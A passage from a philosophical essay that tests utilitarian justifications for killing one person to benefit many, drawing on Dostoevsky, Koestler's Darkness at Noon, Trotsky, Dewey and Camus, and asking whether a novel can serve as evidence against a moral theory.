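He then argues that consequentialists who count killing itself as bad have given up the assumption that acting is only producing effects. He imagines a villain who can make people vanish just by willing it. In one case, five people are about to vanish, and the villain saves them by making a sixth vanish instead. In another, all six are about to vanish, and the villain can save either the five or the one. He saves the five. Both cases end with one person gone and five alive, so if acting is only producing effects, the villain did the same thing in both. Anyone who thinks he did something worse in the first case, because he killed somebody, believes that there is more to an act than its effects.

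So these consequentialists rely on a distinction that their own reason for being consequentialists doesn't allow. They could reply that the outcome is bad because it includes the violation of a right. Muñoz answers that "violation" either still refers to the act of killing or implies that rights give people reasons of their own, as deontologists have always said. He concludes that consequentialism is most compelling "when it lets us get away with murder".

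His argument doesn't apply to utilitarians like Smart, and he doesn't claim that it does. They accept that the murder would be right if the total favored it, and they don't try to show that it is wrong by adding its badness to the total.

A consequentialist could also deny that the compelling idea depends on a theory of action. People may care how others' lives go, and find it strange that morality should ever forbid making those lives go better overall, without having any view about what an act is. Muñoz could reply that they already treat their acts only as ways of changing the world, and that this is the assumption he means. A utilitarian may then ask what else should matter when someone is deciding whether a hundred people will be helped, and a deontologist will answer that it matters who would be killed to help them.

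## Does the answer change when a party or a state does the killing?

The student in the tavern imagines one person killing for the good of a hundred strangers. Governments and revolutionary parties have killed far more people and given much the same reason. Arthur Koestler, a Hungarian-born journalist, left the Communist Party in 1938. In his novel *Darkness at Noon* (1940), two old revolutionaries argue about Raskolnikov in a prison in an unnamed country that is plainly the Soviet Union.

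The Party has arrested Rubashov, one of its veterans, and wants him to confess in public to crimes he didn't commit, as Stalin's prosecutors demanded in the Moscow trials of the 1930s. *Arthur Koestler's Trail of Darkness* (Taylor, 2016) describes how Rubashov begins to think about people who died because of him. When the Party accused Arlova, his secretary and lover, she named him as her main witness. He publicly disowned her, and the Party executed her. Now guards drag Bogrov, a naval commander, whimpering past Rubashov's cell to his death. Later that day Rubashov's interrogator, an old friend named Ivanov, visits him, and Rubashov asks whether he remembers Raskolnikov.

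Koestler wrote in German, and his companion Daphne Hardy translated the book almost as soon as he wrote it. They lost the German typescript when they fled Paris, and readers knew the novel through Hardy's English until a student found a copy of the typescript in a Swiss publisher's files. Philip Boehm's translation of the recovered text appeared in 2019. Michael Scammell, Koestler's biographer, explains in the National Endowment for the Humanities' *Revisiting Arthur Koestler’s Darkness at Noon* that Hardy left out some passages and didn't know Soviet prison jargon. *Logic Alone, All Love Laid by* (Chhabra, 2019) quotes Boehm's version of one line from the scene with Ivanov, and it differs from Hardy's only in wording. Hardy's Ivanov calls God's methods "pretty unfair and theatrical", and Boehm's calls God "a bit theatrical and not very fair". The 2019 edition drops an epigraph about pity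 that Koestler credited to *Crime and Punishment* and that Chhabra calls apocryphal.

### The argument in the cell

In Hardy's translation, Rubashov says the problem is whether Raskolnikov, who is "young and talented", may kill a woman who is "old and utterly useless to the world". He leaves out the hundred young people, so he repeats the student's ranking of lives but not the exchange of one life for a hundred. He says "the equation does not stand" because Raskolnikov has to kill a second person, which nobody could have foreseen, and because he discovers that "twice two are not four when the mathematical units are human beings".

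Ivanov thinks every copy of the novel should be burnt. If nobody may apply arithmetic to human lives, he says, a battalion commander may not sacrifice a patrol to save a regiment, and the Party may not sacrifice "fools like Bogrov", even if enemies will otherwise shell its coastal towns in a couple of years. Rubashov objects that these examples come from war, which is abnormal. Ivanov answers that the world has been in an abnormal state since the invention of the steam engine. He thinks Raskolnikov is a fool and a criminal only because he kills in "his personal interest". He says "the equation would stand" if Raskolnikov had killed the old woman on the Party's orders, to increase strike funds or set up an illegal press.

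Rubashov's point about the second victim does Ivanov little harm, since a party planning the murder could count a possible witness among the costs.

### Twice two

Raskolnikov never makes the discovery that Rubashov credits him with. On the evening he gives himself up, he tells Dunya that he is "further than ever from seeing that what I did was a crime", and in prison he regrets only a blunder. Rubashov makes the discovery himself, after hearing Bogrov and imagining Arlova's last moments.

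Avishai, in *What ‘Darkness At Noon’ Tells Us About Our Current Political Moment*, thinks Rubashov makes his point "not quite cogently" and takes him to mean that people should not be mere means to higher ends, which are usually somebody else's. That is a better claim than the one about arithmetic. A lifeboat crew who can reach either four people or two should normally go to the four, and they need ordinary arithmetic to decide that. Rubashov only needs to say that counting people doesn't entitle anyone to kill them.

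His choice of words has a history in the nineteenth-century quarrel about utilitarianism. Matthew Taunton argues in *2 + 2 = 5* that writers on the Soviet Union continued this quarrel and applied its terms to communism. In Charles Dickens's *Hard Times*, Gradgrind insists that two and two are four until he learns to be a loving father. Turgenev's Bazarov says that nothing matters except that two and two are four. Gradgrind belonged to the British establishment and Bazarov to the Russian radicals, but both trusted in arithmetic. In the 1930s the English journalist Malcolm Muggeridge, who had come back from Moscow disillusioned, compared Communists to schoolchildren reciting a multiplication table. George Bernard Shaw meant the same comparison as a compliment, and accepted that people would die for the sake of progress.

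The comparison between communism and utilitarianism is loose, though, because a utilitarian can object to a false total as strongly as anyone. Muggeridge also complained that the Soviet statistics were bogus. The American journalist Eugene Lyons saw "2 + 2 = 5" in electric lights on Moscow housefronts, a slogan celebrating the completion of the Five-Year Plan in four years.

Koestler's own objection was that the calculation reduces a person to a number. In one of Franco's prisons during the Spanish Civil War, he came to feel that he and his fellow prisoners were responsible for each other. In a later memoir, which Taunton quotes, he wrote that in Communist ethics his friend Nicholas was only "a mathematical unit", the result of dividing ten thousand militiamen by ten thousand. Bentham's sum instead starts with what each person would gain or lose, so whoever does it properly has to find out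 something about Nicholas before adding him to the rest, though the result may still require his death.

### What the Party's order changes

Ivanov thinks a party's order changes the answer because it removes the killer's personal interest. But the student in the tavern had already removed that interest by proposing to give the money to strangers. Anyone who believes that the end justifies the means should accept the student's argument even without a party's order.

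Giving the money to a strike fund changes who benefits, but it doesn't show that the strikers' gains make up for the old woman's loss. Nor does it show that the best total makes it right to kill someone who has not consented, and she has consented to neither the Party's plan nor Raskolnikov's.

The student assumes, without saying so, that the killer would get the money and spend it as promised. A party can make this more likely by watching the flat beforehand, ordering him to hand over the purse and checking the amount. In the invented example where the plan had a 3% chance of working, the killer had only a 30% chance of spending the money on strangers. If party discipline raised that to 90%, the expected benefit would triple from 15 years to 45, well above the loss of 21.3 years.

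Money in a strike fund has further to go before it does anyone good, however. The strike has to succeed and the workers' lives have to improve. Suppose this lowers the chance of lasting good from 50% to 5%. The expected benefit is then

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 500 = 4.5 years,

and the killing fails the test again. The Party can reply that a successful strike would help ten thousand workers, not a hundred, which raises the figure to 450 years. If it counts future generations, it can make the total almost as large as it likes. Rubashov once reasoned like this himself, writing in his prison diary that every wrong idea is "a crime committed against future generations". The people who want the killing are again supplying the figures, and a party in power can arrest anyone who questions them.

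Mill's argument about security also applies more strongly to a party than to a lone murderer like Raskolnikov. An organisation that kills people whenever their deaths would be useful makes everyone insecure, including its own members. In *Darkness at Noon*, the Party later executes Ivanov, Rubashov's first interrogator.

### The patrol and the pawnbroker

Ivanov's best example is the commander, because most people think he may sacrifice the patrol. Suppose a regiment of 1,000 will lose 300 soldiers unless a patrol of 20 holds a bridge and dies there. If the commander chooses the patrol by lot, each soldier's risk of death falls from 30% to 2%. Before the draw, every soldier therefore has a reason to want a commander who will do this. The twenty who die still lose everything, but they were not simply used for other people's safety, because the plan had lowered their own risk too.

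The pawnbroker takes no part in such a draw. The killing raises her risk of death from very low to nearly certain, and she never stood to gain anything from it. The commander can also hope that the patrol survives, whereas the pawnbroker's death is part of Raskolnikov's plan.

This doesn't justify every military sacrifice. Conscripts may never have agreed to fight, and the state may have put them in danger for a bad cause. A commander who always sends the company he despises isn't sharing out the risk. But someone can approve of the patrol's mission and condemn the killing of the pawnbroker without contradiction.

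Bogrov's case is much closer to the pawnbroker's. He wanted large submarines with a long range and the Party wanted small ones, so the Party shot him. No enemy was attacking, and he had not taken part in a fair lottery. Ivanov goes straight from the patrol to Bogrov as if they were the same case.

Rubashov concedes too much when he replies only that Ivanov's examples come from war. He seems to accept the arithmetic in wartime, so Ivanov can answer that it is always wartime.

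### Two moralities

Ivanov claims that there are only two conceptions of ethics. The first, which he calls anti-vivisection morality, is "Christian and humane", treats the individual as sacrosanct and forbids applying arithmetic to people. The second, vivisection morality, holds that a collective aim justifies all means, so the community may use a person as "an experimentation rabbit or a sacrificial lamb". He says that only "humbugs and dilettantes" try to mix the two, and that anyone with power soon has to choose the second. He challenges Rubashov to name one state that has really followed a Christian policy, and says there isn't one.

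People often mix the two, sometimes reasonably. Someone can forbid killing an innocent person for money, allow it when thousands would otherwise die, and count only gains large enough to compare with a life. These limits may look arbitrary, but that is a reason to argue about where to set them.

Ivanov may well be right that no government has fully respected human life. But that doesn't show that governments can't differ in how much they respect it, or that they were right when they failed to. Probably no state has ever been free of corruption either, and that doesn't make it acceptable for officials to take bribes.

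Ivanov's own morality can also be judged by its results. The sacrifices are supposed to achieve the collective aim, yet Rubashov told him at their first interrogation that the Party had lost touch with the masses it was supposed to serve. As Chhabra observes, all his ruthlessness seems to have produced a brutal dictatorship and no material improvement in people's lives. Ivanov can reply that it is too early to judge, but he could say that indefinitely, whatever the results.

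Rubashov makes none of these replies. He thinks that Ivanov is logically right about everything, and he soon agrees to confess.

### Blood "spilt like champagne"

Raskolnikov had already compared himself with rulers who kill. In Part VI, chapter 7, just before he goes to the police, Dunya suggests that facing the suffering half atones for his crime. "Crime? What crime?" he shouts. When she says he has shed blood, he replies that blood has always flowed in streams and "is spilt like champagne", and that the men who shed it are crowned and later called benefactors of mankind. He can't understand why "bombarding people by regular siege is more honourable".

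Ivanov thinks the old woman's murder would be right if the proper authority ordered it, while Raskolnikov thinks that authority makes no difference and that he is therefore no worse than a general. A utilitarian would side with Raskolnikov on this. Raskolnikov also has a point about sieges, which kill people as harmless as Lizaveta. But if we judge him and the conquerors by the same standard, we may have to condemn them all. He adds that he would have been "crowned with glory" if he had succeeded. This may be true, but being admired for an act doesn't show that the act deserves admiration. Dostoevsky, who later supported a war himself, gives Dunya no argument in reply, only a look of anguish that stops her brother.

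Rahv denies that Raskolnikov belongs with political killers. He writes that only an appeal to historical necessity can vindicate a terrorist, if anything can, and that Raskolnikov cannot make that appeal. This describes Raskolnikov's motives fairly, but necessity adds less to the student's argument than it seems to. If the outcome will come about whatever anyone does, nobody needs to kill for it. If it will come about only when somebody kills, the terrorist has to show this, just as the student had to show that nothing short of murder would help his hundred young people.

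### Trotsky and Dewey

In "Their Morals and Ours," published in The New International in June 1938, Leon Trotsky tries to explain what could justify killing for the Russian Revolution, which he had helped lead before Stalin drove him into exile. He argues that English utilitarianism "fully coincides" with the maxim that the end justifies the means, because Bentham and Mill call any means moral if it leads to the common welfare. Trotsky accepts the maxim but says the end needs justifying too. His own end is to increase humanity's power over nature and abolish people's power over one another.

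Trotsky judges means by their results, as utilitarians do, but he doesn't begin by counting everyone's interests equally. He thinks rules binding on everybody lose their force as class struggle sharpens. He won't judge a slave-owner who uses violence to chain a slave by the same standard as a slave who uses violence to break the chains. A utilitarian can also judge the two differently, because their violence has very different results, but has to include the slave-owner's pain in the sum.

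Trotsky rejects methods that deceive the workers or set them against each other, and he opposes individual terrorism because it can't replace a mass movement. He might therefore have rejected Ivanov's plan to kill a pawnbroker for strike funds, but only because it would not help the cause. He would not have objected that she was innocent, since he writes that civil war is unthinkable "without murdering old men, old women and children". He also takes full responsibility for a 1919 decree that made hostages of the relatives of disloyal commanders, though he says it led to hardly any executions. These hostages resemble the pawnbroker more closely than Ivanov's patrol does, because they had attacked nobody and the government put their lives at risk to control what other people did.

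The American philosopher Dewey (1938), in *On Their Morals and Ours*, agreed with Trotsky that only consequences can justify a means. But he distinguished the aim people have in mind from the consequences they actually bring about, just as a builder's idea of a house guides the work but is different from the house itself. Dewey thought the maxim that the end justifies the means had a bad reputation because people with sincere aims felt excused from checking what their methods would do.

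Dewey argued that if Trotsky had followed his own principle, he would have examined every method that might liberate mankind. Instead, Trotsky deduced his method from the class struggle, which he called the "law of all laws". Dewey compared this to a doctor who thinks that one law of biology reveals the only way to health and that no further investigation is needed. Even if class struggle were the law of history, it might not lead to liberation, and there would still be many ways to conduct it.

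New Politics' *Revisiting Their Morals and Ours* stresses that this was Dewey's main objection and that he did not object to judging means by ends. It also denies that Trotsky approved of the maxim, a claim that is hard to reconcile with his statement that a means "can be justified only by its end".

Dewey's criticism also applies to Ivanov, who treats the Party's command as if it were evidence that the killing would do good. But Dewey rejected appeals to conscience and eternal truths as firmly as Trotsky did. If an honest investigation found that killing the pawnbroker would have the best consequences, his essay would give him no grounds for forbidding it. He asks the student to check the facts much more carefully but doesn't challenge the premise that good enough results make a killing right.

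Trotsky and Koestler both quote lines by the German socialist Ferdinand Lassalle about how ends and means depend on each other. Hardy's translation includes the phrase "changing one, you change the other too". This is a practical warning for Ivanov's strike fund, because a party that raises money by killing old women will promote people who are willing to do it, and those people will decide how to spend the money.

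### A killer who expects to die

The French writer Albert Camus thought some political killing could be defended, within limits. According to *Camus and Political Violence* (2018), his model was Ivan Kaliayev, a Russian Socialist Revolutionary who assassinated the tsar's uncle, Grand Duke Sergei, in 1905. In Camus's play *The Just Assassins* (1949), Kaliayev is about to throw a bomb at the Grand Duke's carriage when he sees the duke's niece and nephew inside, and he holds back. His comrade Stepan thinks he should have thrown it. Kaliayev kills the Grand Duke at the next attempt, and the police arrest him. The duke's widow offers to have his life spared if he admits to being a murderer. As TheCollector's *Sartre vs. Camus on When It’s Okay to Get Your Hands Dirty* recounts, he tells her that he must die for what he has done, and that if he did not, he *would* be a murderer.

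His answer has puzzled critics, and it makes no sense by the student's arithmetic. If the pawnbroker's killer also gave up 40 years of his own life, the balance in favour of the killing would fall from 492 years to 452. A utilitarian could defend such a rule only for its effects, since people who expect to die for a killing will seldom kill for their own advantage. The rule doesn't give the victim back any of the years she has lost. A willingness to die also doesn't show that the cause is good, because fanatics have it too.

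Still, Kaliayev believes, as Ivanov does not, that a killing he thinks necessary remains a wrong he has to answer for. The student also spoke of a crime, but he expected the benefits to other people to wipe it out. Raskolnikov gives himself up to be punished the same evening he denies having committed any crime.

Kaliayev's refusal to kill the children bears more directly on the tavern argument than his readiness to die. He can at least claim that the Grand Duke, who helped to rule an autocracy, was answerable for its violence, though killing him may not have been necessary to stop any of it. The children threatened nobody and were in the carriage by chance, just as Lizaveta walked into the flat by chance. Stepan would have accepted their deaths in order to kill the Grand Duke, but Kaliayev lowered his arm when he saw them.

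## Did Dostoevsky himself reject sacrificing one person for many?

Dostoevsky had already asked a harder question than the one Kaliayev faced. *The Brothers Karamazov* (1879–80) asks whether it would be right to kill one child to make the whole human race happy. He asked this again in his own name in an 1880 speech about the poet Alexander Pushkin. Both times he plainly expected the answer to be no. Yet in 1877 he had welcomed a war and defended it partly by comparing amounts of bloodshed, so it isn't obvious that he kept to this principle himself.

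### The architect's choice

In Book V, chapter 4 of *The Brothers Karamazov*, Ivan tells his brother Alyosha, a novice in a monastery, about children whom adults have tortured. One is a five-year-old girl whose parents lock her in a freezing outhouse at night. Ivan then asks whether Alyosha would agree to be the architect of a human destiny in which everyone is finally happy and at peace, if he first had to torture to death "one tiny creature", such as that girl. "No, I wouldn't consent," Alyosha says in Garnett's translation.

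Ivan is arguing about God. He thinks nobody, including God, has the right to bring about eternal harmony through a child's suffering, and he refuses his own place in it. Dostoevsky meant the rest of the novel to answer Ivan's rebellion, so we can't assume that Ivan's question expresses Dostoevsky's own view.

Dostoevsky's speech on Pushkin is better evidence. He gave it in Moscow on 8 June 1880, at a festival for a new statue of the poet, and Kimball's *The Great Pushkin Celebration of 1880* reprints it in English. Dostoevsky discusses Tatyana, the heroine of *Eugene Onegin*, who loves Onegin but won't leave her husband, a general, for him. He asks, "Can anyone build his happiness on the unhappiness of another?" and then repeats Ivan's question almost word for word, but replaces the child with "simply an honest old man" who is proud of his young wife. The man is "not a Shakespeare", and some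 people may find him ridiculous. Dostoevsky is rejecting the student's ranking of lives, because the old man doesn't have to be worth anything to anyone else.

Unlike the pawnbroker, the girl and the old man harm nobody, and the architect knows that everyone will benefit, whereas the student's plan to help a hundred others depends on a chain of unlikely events. In the formula for the tavern argument, *h* is 0, *n* is the whole of mankind, and there is no probability to multiply by. A utilitarian who condemned Raskolnikov for his bad figures can't make that objection here, and has to take the architect's job or give up the theory. The architect also tortures the victim, though, so some of our horror may be at the torture rather than the exchange.

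A utilitarian can draw a good reply from Ivan's own stories: if Alyosha refuses, parents will go on locking little girls in outhouses. A deontologist can answer that those parents are responsible for what they do, while the architect would be a torturer himself, but refusing would still allow more suffering than Ivan admits.

Dostoevsky goes further in the speech than Ivan does. He says Tatyana would give up her happiness even if it were "infinitely greater than the unhappiness of this old man". He therefore accepts that the total could favour leaving the old man but denies that this would make it right, which amounts to rejecting premise 7 of the tavern argument. His objection does not depend on giving the old man's suffering a very large value.

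Dostoevsky also asks whether the people in the finished palace would accept happiness that came from such a source, while the student never asks whether his hundred young people would take the money if they knew where it came from. But people often benefit from old wrongs without choosing to. The inhabitants of Saint Petersburg, for example, live in a city that conscripted labourers died in large numbers to build. In the same speech Dostoevsky praises the reforms of Peter the Great, who conscripted those labourers, for serving a purpose grander than "narrow utilitarianism". One can value what Peter achieved and condemn how he did it, but Dostoevsky doesn't mention the labourers.

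Dostoevsky himself raises the objection that Tatyana saves the general but ruins Onegin. He answers that Onegin loves only a passing fancy and would mock his own happiness the next day. A utilitarian could give the same answer, and it leaves open what she should do if Onegin's love would last. Her wedding vow also complicates the example, because she has promised the general to be faithful, whereas nobody had promised the pawnbroker anything.

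### The Turk and the child

Russia declared war on the Ottoman Empire in April 1877, a year after Ottoman forces had massacred Christian civilians while putting down a revolt in Bulgaria. Dostoevsky supported the war in his monthly journal, *A Writer's Diary*. According to an essay in the magazine Berfrois, Tolstoy distrusted the enthusiasm for the war and said so in the last part of *Anna Karenina*.

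In Part 8, chapter 15, which RevoltLib reprints in English, the landowner Levin argues about the war with his half-brother, who compares it to meeting drunken men beating a woman or a child in the street. Levin says he would not kill the men. When his half-brother insists that he would, Levin answers, "I don't know."

Dostoevsky replied in the *Diary* for July and August 1877. He imagines Levin in Bulgaria with a rifle and bayonet, two steps from a Turk who is about to put out a small boy's eyes with a needle. Dostoevsky urges Levin to pull the boy away, to push the Turk if he has to, and to kill the Turk if he draws a sabre and won't let go. Dostoevsky's Levin decides that one can't kill a Turk and goes home to his wife. This is unfair to Tolstoy's Levin, who had only said that he didn't know what he would do.

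Dostoevsky allows Levin to kill a man only if the man is in the act of maiming a child and lesser force has failed. This permission doesn't depend on adding up lives or years, since one man dies to save one child, and Levin could still shoot if the Turk had forty useful years ahead of him and the boy only a few weeks. It fits the usual view that an attacker can be liable to defensive force. It doesn't support killing the pawnbroker, who was alone at home and attacking no one when Raskolnikov rang the bell.

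But wars also kill people who threaten no one, and Dostoevsky's general defence of the Russo-Turkish War goes much further. In April 1877 he wrote in the *Diary* that "even more blood might be shed without a war", and that wars between nations usually achieve peace with "the least amount of bloodshed" (Kenneth Lantz's translation, extracted in Russian Life's *The Grand Illusion*, 2007). The people who die in a war are mostly not the people who would have died without it, so this argument is a form of aggregation. He may have been arguing on his opponents' terms, since they had complained about bloodshed, and anyone who defends a war has to show that it won't do far more harm than it prevents.

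That excuse doesn't apply to his next argument. "We also need this war for ourselves," he wrote, because a long peace makes people cruel, cowardly and selfish, and war would clear the air. Johnson's Russia List's *Making sense of war* quotes a translation of the chapter, titled "Does shed blood save us?", in which he says that a war for a generous purpose "heals the soul". By this argument, Turkish conscripts die partly so that Russians can become better people. He also expected war and victory to bring "a new word", which is what Raskolnikov expected from his extraordinary men. In June 1876 he had already written that Constantinople would be Russia's.

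Dostoevsky could say that the soldiers were sacrificing themselves. He describes peasants who wanted to go and fight, and about 5,000 Russian volunteers had joined the Serbian army in 1876. But conscripts made up most of the Russian army in 1877, and around 10,000 soldiers died of hunger and disease while holding the Shipka Pass.

The best evidence that Dostoevsky was being consistent is a passage from February 1877, in which he pictures children strolling safely along Nevsky Prospect in Petersburg and says that this civilisation depends on "flaying the skin from our own brothers" at its edge. He thought Europe's peace already rested on other people's suffering, and that going to war was a way of refusing to benefit from it. However, this treats leaving people to their torturers as sacrificing them. If it is, then Alyosha sacrifices all the other children in Ivan's stories when he refuses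 to secure humanity's happiness by torturing one child.

### God as a merchant

In *Redemption and the Merchant God*, the American scholar Susan McReynolds (2008) argues that Dostoevsky held firmly to three convictions: that children are sacred, that ethics is incompatible with calculation, and that the moral rules for individuals also bind every authority. Together, these convictions made it hard for him to accept the Crucifixion. If God the Father gave up an innocent son for everyone else's benefit, he did what Ivan's architect must not do. Dostoevsky hated this kind of exchange, but as a Christian he depended on it for his salvation.

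Alyosha refuses to build happiness on a child's blood, but he then tells Ivan that Christ can forgive everything because he gave his own innocent blood for all. In a review of McReynolds's *Redemption and the Merchant God*, Rudolf Neuhäuser (2009) cites a note she found in Dostoevsky's papers, in which the Grand Inquisitor, a churchman in a story Ivan tells, calls God a merchant. The Russian word for redemption, like the English one, can mean either saving a soul or paying off a debt.

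McReynolds connects this with Dostoevsky's antisemitism. In her view, his doubts about the Crucifixion led him to "invent the Jews as a repository of what he found objectionable" in his own faith, and to assign the parts he could approve of to what he called the Russian idea. In the 1870s he described gaining from an innocent person's suffering as a Jewish principle. He saw it in the policy of Benjamin Disraeli, the British prime minister and a Christian from a Jewish family, who he believed was sacrificing the Balkan Slavs to high politics.

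Neuhäuser calls McReynolds's book astonishing and predicts that some of Dostoevsky's admirers will resist it vehemently, above all those who deny that he was an antisemite. He notes that she treats the novels and the journalism as the same kind of source, and accepts this because she is looking for beliefs that underlie both. I'd be more cautious, because the note about the merchant belongs to a character, and Dostoevsky gave his characters many opinions he opposed.

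Her explanation of the antisemitism is also hard to test. Many Russians of the time hated Jews without being troubled by the Crucifixion, and Dostoevsky may have picked up the prejudice as they did. It is much easier to show that he associated Jews with money and exchange. Even in the tavern scene, the student says that the pawnbroker is "as rich as a Jew". But the people in *Crime and Punishment* who trade in other people's lives are the student, Luzhin and Raskolnikov, all Russians, so Dostoevsky contradicted his own novel when he later called such trading a Jewish idea.

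Meerson's reading of the novel removes much of the conflict. According to Meerson, Dostoevsky thought sacrifice was right only when people sacrificed themselves freely and lovingly, and the novel contrasts Raskolnikov's ideology with the self-sacrifice of Sonya, Dunya and others like them. Meerson makes an exception for Christ, "who was sacrificed for everyone". A believer may not need the exception, because Christians also teach that Christ accepted his death and that he is himself God. The disagreement with McReynolds is then about whether the Father gave the Son, which would make God act as Ivan's architect, or Christ gave himself, which would be closer to what Sonya does.

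The same question arises about Raskolnikov's recovery in the epilogue, after he has killed two women. A reader who has McReynolds's merchant in mind may feel that their deaths made it possible. The narrator does say that Raskolnikov would have to "pay dearly" for his new life, but through his own striving and suffering. In the Pushkin speech, too, Dostoevsky says that "man must pay for truth", by which he means working on himself. Tatiana Kasatkina, whom McReynolds quotes in her 2009 *Introduction* to an issue of *Dostoevsky Studies*, compares the ending to Jesus raising Lazarus, which is a gift rather than a purchase. These readings don't change the fact that Alyona Ivanovna and Lizaveta never agreed to contribute to anyone's salvation.

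### A rule that fits most of it

Much of what Dostoevsky wrote fits a fairly simple rule. People may give up their own happiness or lives, and they may kill an attacker when nothing less will stop him. But they may not kill or torture someone who threatens nobody, however much others would gain.

| Case | Who pays | What the rule implies | What Dostoevsky thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tatyana gives up Onegin | Mainly Tatyana | Allowed | Right |
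| The architect tortures one person | The girl or the old man | Forbidden | Wrong |
| Levin kills the Turk | An attacker | Allowed | Right |
| War to free the Bulgarians | Ottoman troops, Russian conscripts, villagers | Allowed only in part | Right |
| War to improve the Russian character | The same people | Forbidden | Right |

The rule forbids killing the pawnbroker and allows killing the Turk, and neither judgment depends on counting lives. It is therefore a reply to utilitarians who say that anyone willing to shoot the Turk has already agreed to weigh lives.

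A ban on sacrificing one person for many is hard to reconcile with Dostoevsky's support for the war for the Bulgarians. Almost any army that fights will kill some villagers, so a defender of that war has to add that soldiers may cause such deaths if they don't aim at them and the deaths are few compared with the lives saved. Dostoevsky can accept this comparison of lives and still forbid the architect's plan, because the architect intends the victim's death. But this reasoning doesn't justify a war to heal Russian souls, so he would have to give up that argument.

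Dostoevsky's inconsistency doesn't weaken the objection to utilitarianism. Ivan's question is just as hard for a utilitarian whoever asks it, and if killing harmless people for others' benefit is wrong, it was still wrong when Dostoevsky argued for it. His inconsistency matters more to readers who accept the principle because they trust his moral insight. In 1877 he felt the suffering of the Bulgarians intensely but wrote very little about the people who would die in the war to save them. The student in the tavern makes a similar mistake when his pity for a hundred young people makes it easy for him to justify killing the pawnbroker, whom he doesn't pity.

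## Can a novel count as evidence against a moral theory?

Readers who don't trust Dostoevsky's moral insight can object that *Crime and Punishment* shows only what he wanted to happen. He decided that Lizaveta would come home and that Raskolnikov would overlook the 1,500 roubles and be ill and wretched afterwards. When he offered the story to Katkov, he had already planned for unexpected feelings to torment the murderer into giving himself up. Another storyteller can choose a different ending, as Woody Allen did in his film *Match Point* (2005), where a man who has been reading *Crime and Punishment* shoots his lover and her elderly neighbour and gets away with both murders.

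### The author arranged the outcome

An event counts as evidence against a theory only if it is more likely to happen when the theory is false than when it is true. Let *U* mean that utilitarianism is true, and *M* that Dostoevsky makes his murderer miserable. The strength of the evidence against utilitarianism is the ratio

P(*M* | not *U*) ÷ P(*M* | *U*).

Dostoevsky disliked the radicals' ideas and would probably have made Raskolnikov miserable whether or not utilitarianism is true. If the probability that he would do so is 0.9 in both cases, the likelihood ratio is 1, and a reader who was 50% sure of utilitarianism before reading the novel should still be 50% sure afterward.

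An admirer can answer that Dostoevsky wrote this ending because he saw something true about murder, which would make the ratio higher than 1. But that argument depends on his reliability as a judge of morals, and his belief that a war would be good for Russian souls is a reason to doubt it.

As evidence, Raskolnikov's feelings have the same weakness. People can feel guilty when they have done nothing wrong, as a careful driver may after hitting a child who ran into the road. Hare would expect a decent person to feel terrible after killing someone, even in the rare case where killing was best. So Raskolnikov's guilt, where he feels any, fits utilitarianism as well as it fits the opposing view.

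Much of Raskolnikov's suffering isn't guilt. Soon after the murders, a woman on a bridge takes him for a beggar and gives him twenty copecks. He throws the coin into the water and feels that he has "cut himself off from everyone and from everything" (Part II, chapter 2). A utilitarian can count this loneliness as another harm caused by the killing.

### Shestov's charge

The Russian philosopher Lev Shestov (1866–1938) thought that Dostoevsky punishes Raskolnikov for weakness but never refutes him. Shestov began his career by reading Dostoevsky and Tolstoy through Nietzsche, according to Cambridge University Library's *The Philosophy of Tragedy*. In *Dostoevsky and Nietzsche* (1903), he argued that Raskolnikov's real tragedy is discovering that he is incapable of breaking the law. He called the murder of the two women a false charge that Dostoevsky brings against his own hero. He also mocked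 the last page, where the narrator promises a story of Raskolnikov's renewal. Shestov thought Dostoevsky never managed to write that story.

Shestov was objecting to how Dostoevsky wins the argument, not recommending murder. Vorozhikhina's *Lev Shestov on crime* mentions an 1898 article on the Dreyfus case in which Shestov opposed exceptional courts as a violation of human rights.

Raskolnikov's collapse shows that he couldn't bear what he had done, but it leaves open whether someone stronger would have been right to do it. A person who reports a friend to the police for a serious crime, and then can't sleep for months, hasn't shown that reporting the friend was wrong. The prison chapter supports this reading, since Raskolnikov regrets there only that he failed and confessed.

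Spiteri adds that the extraordinary man theory predicts the collapse, because Raskolnikov expected ordinary people who mistook themselves for great ones to punish themselves. His misery is consistent with his theory, and only the case of a genuine extraordinary man could test it. Spiteri thinks Dostoevsky takes up that case in Svidrigailov, who shoots himself (Part VI, chapter 6). But the sceptic will say that Dostoevsky arranged that outcome too.

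### An experiment with one subject

The critic A. D. Nuttall subtitled his 1978 study of the novel *Murder as Philosophic Experiment*. Spiteri considers the subtitle apt and connects it with a remark by the Hungarian critic Georg Lukács that Dostoevsky's heroes perform certain acts "in order to know oneself once for all".

This describes Raskolnikov's motive well, but he was experimenting on himself. To test the student's calculation, he would have had to dig up the purse and find out whether the money helped anyone. A laboratory result is also worth having because it can go against the experimenter's wishes, whereas Dostoevsky could decide how Raskolnikov's experiment came out.

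The sceptic shouldn't dismiss the novel just because it is fiction. Noël Carroll points out in *The Wheel of Virtue* (2002) that philosophers' thought experiments are invented stories too. Anyone who rejects *Crime and Punishment* for being invented must also reject Donagan's grandfather and the man on the footbridge. In a thought experiment, the author supplies the facts, the reader judges them, and that judgement is the evidence. By this standard, the evidence against utilitarianism is the reader's conviction that Raskolnikov should not have killed the pawnbroker.

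1. If utilitarianism is true, it was right to kill her.
2. It was not right to kill her.
3. So utilitarianism is false.

The novel makes the second step very convincing, but its plot undermines the first, because Raskolnikov's murders do more harm than good. To support the first step, Dostoevsky would have had to write a book in which the murderer escapes, nobody else suffers, and a hundred families prosper. He came closest in *The Brothers Karamazov*, where Ivan's question about the tortured child takes only a few lines but is a stronger counterexample to utilitarianism than all of *Crime and Punishment*.

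### What the other five hundred pages are for

A long story can still do things that a short example can't. The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum argues in *Love's Knowledge* (1990) that philosophers' examples usually lack the detail, emotional force and uncertainty of good fiction. The examples include only the facts the philosopher has already decided matter, whereas a reader of a novel has to notice what matters, as people do in life.

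The student's speech in the tavern is itself a thin example. He gives the old woman a few bad qualities, doesn't describe the hundred young people, and assumes that the killing will go smoothly. The novel then fills in what he left out, including an unlocked door, a half-sister, a painter whom the police suspect, and a killer who doesn't want the money. Readers can learn from this without trusting Dostoevsky, because they already know that people come home early and that frightened men make mistakes. The story reminds them of this when the student has made them forget it. This is a good reason to doubt his factual premises, but not his moral ones.

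In *Poetic Justice* (1995), Nussbaum examines utilitarian reasoning, mainly as economists use it. She describes it as measuring every good on a single scale, adding the results across people, choosing the largest total, and taking people's desires as given. She thinks that someone who sees the world only in this way will miss differences of quality, the separateness of people, and what their lives are like for them. She wants novels to give the people who calculate a fuller idea of the lives behind the figures, not to replace calculation.

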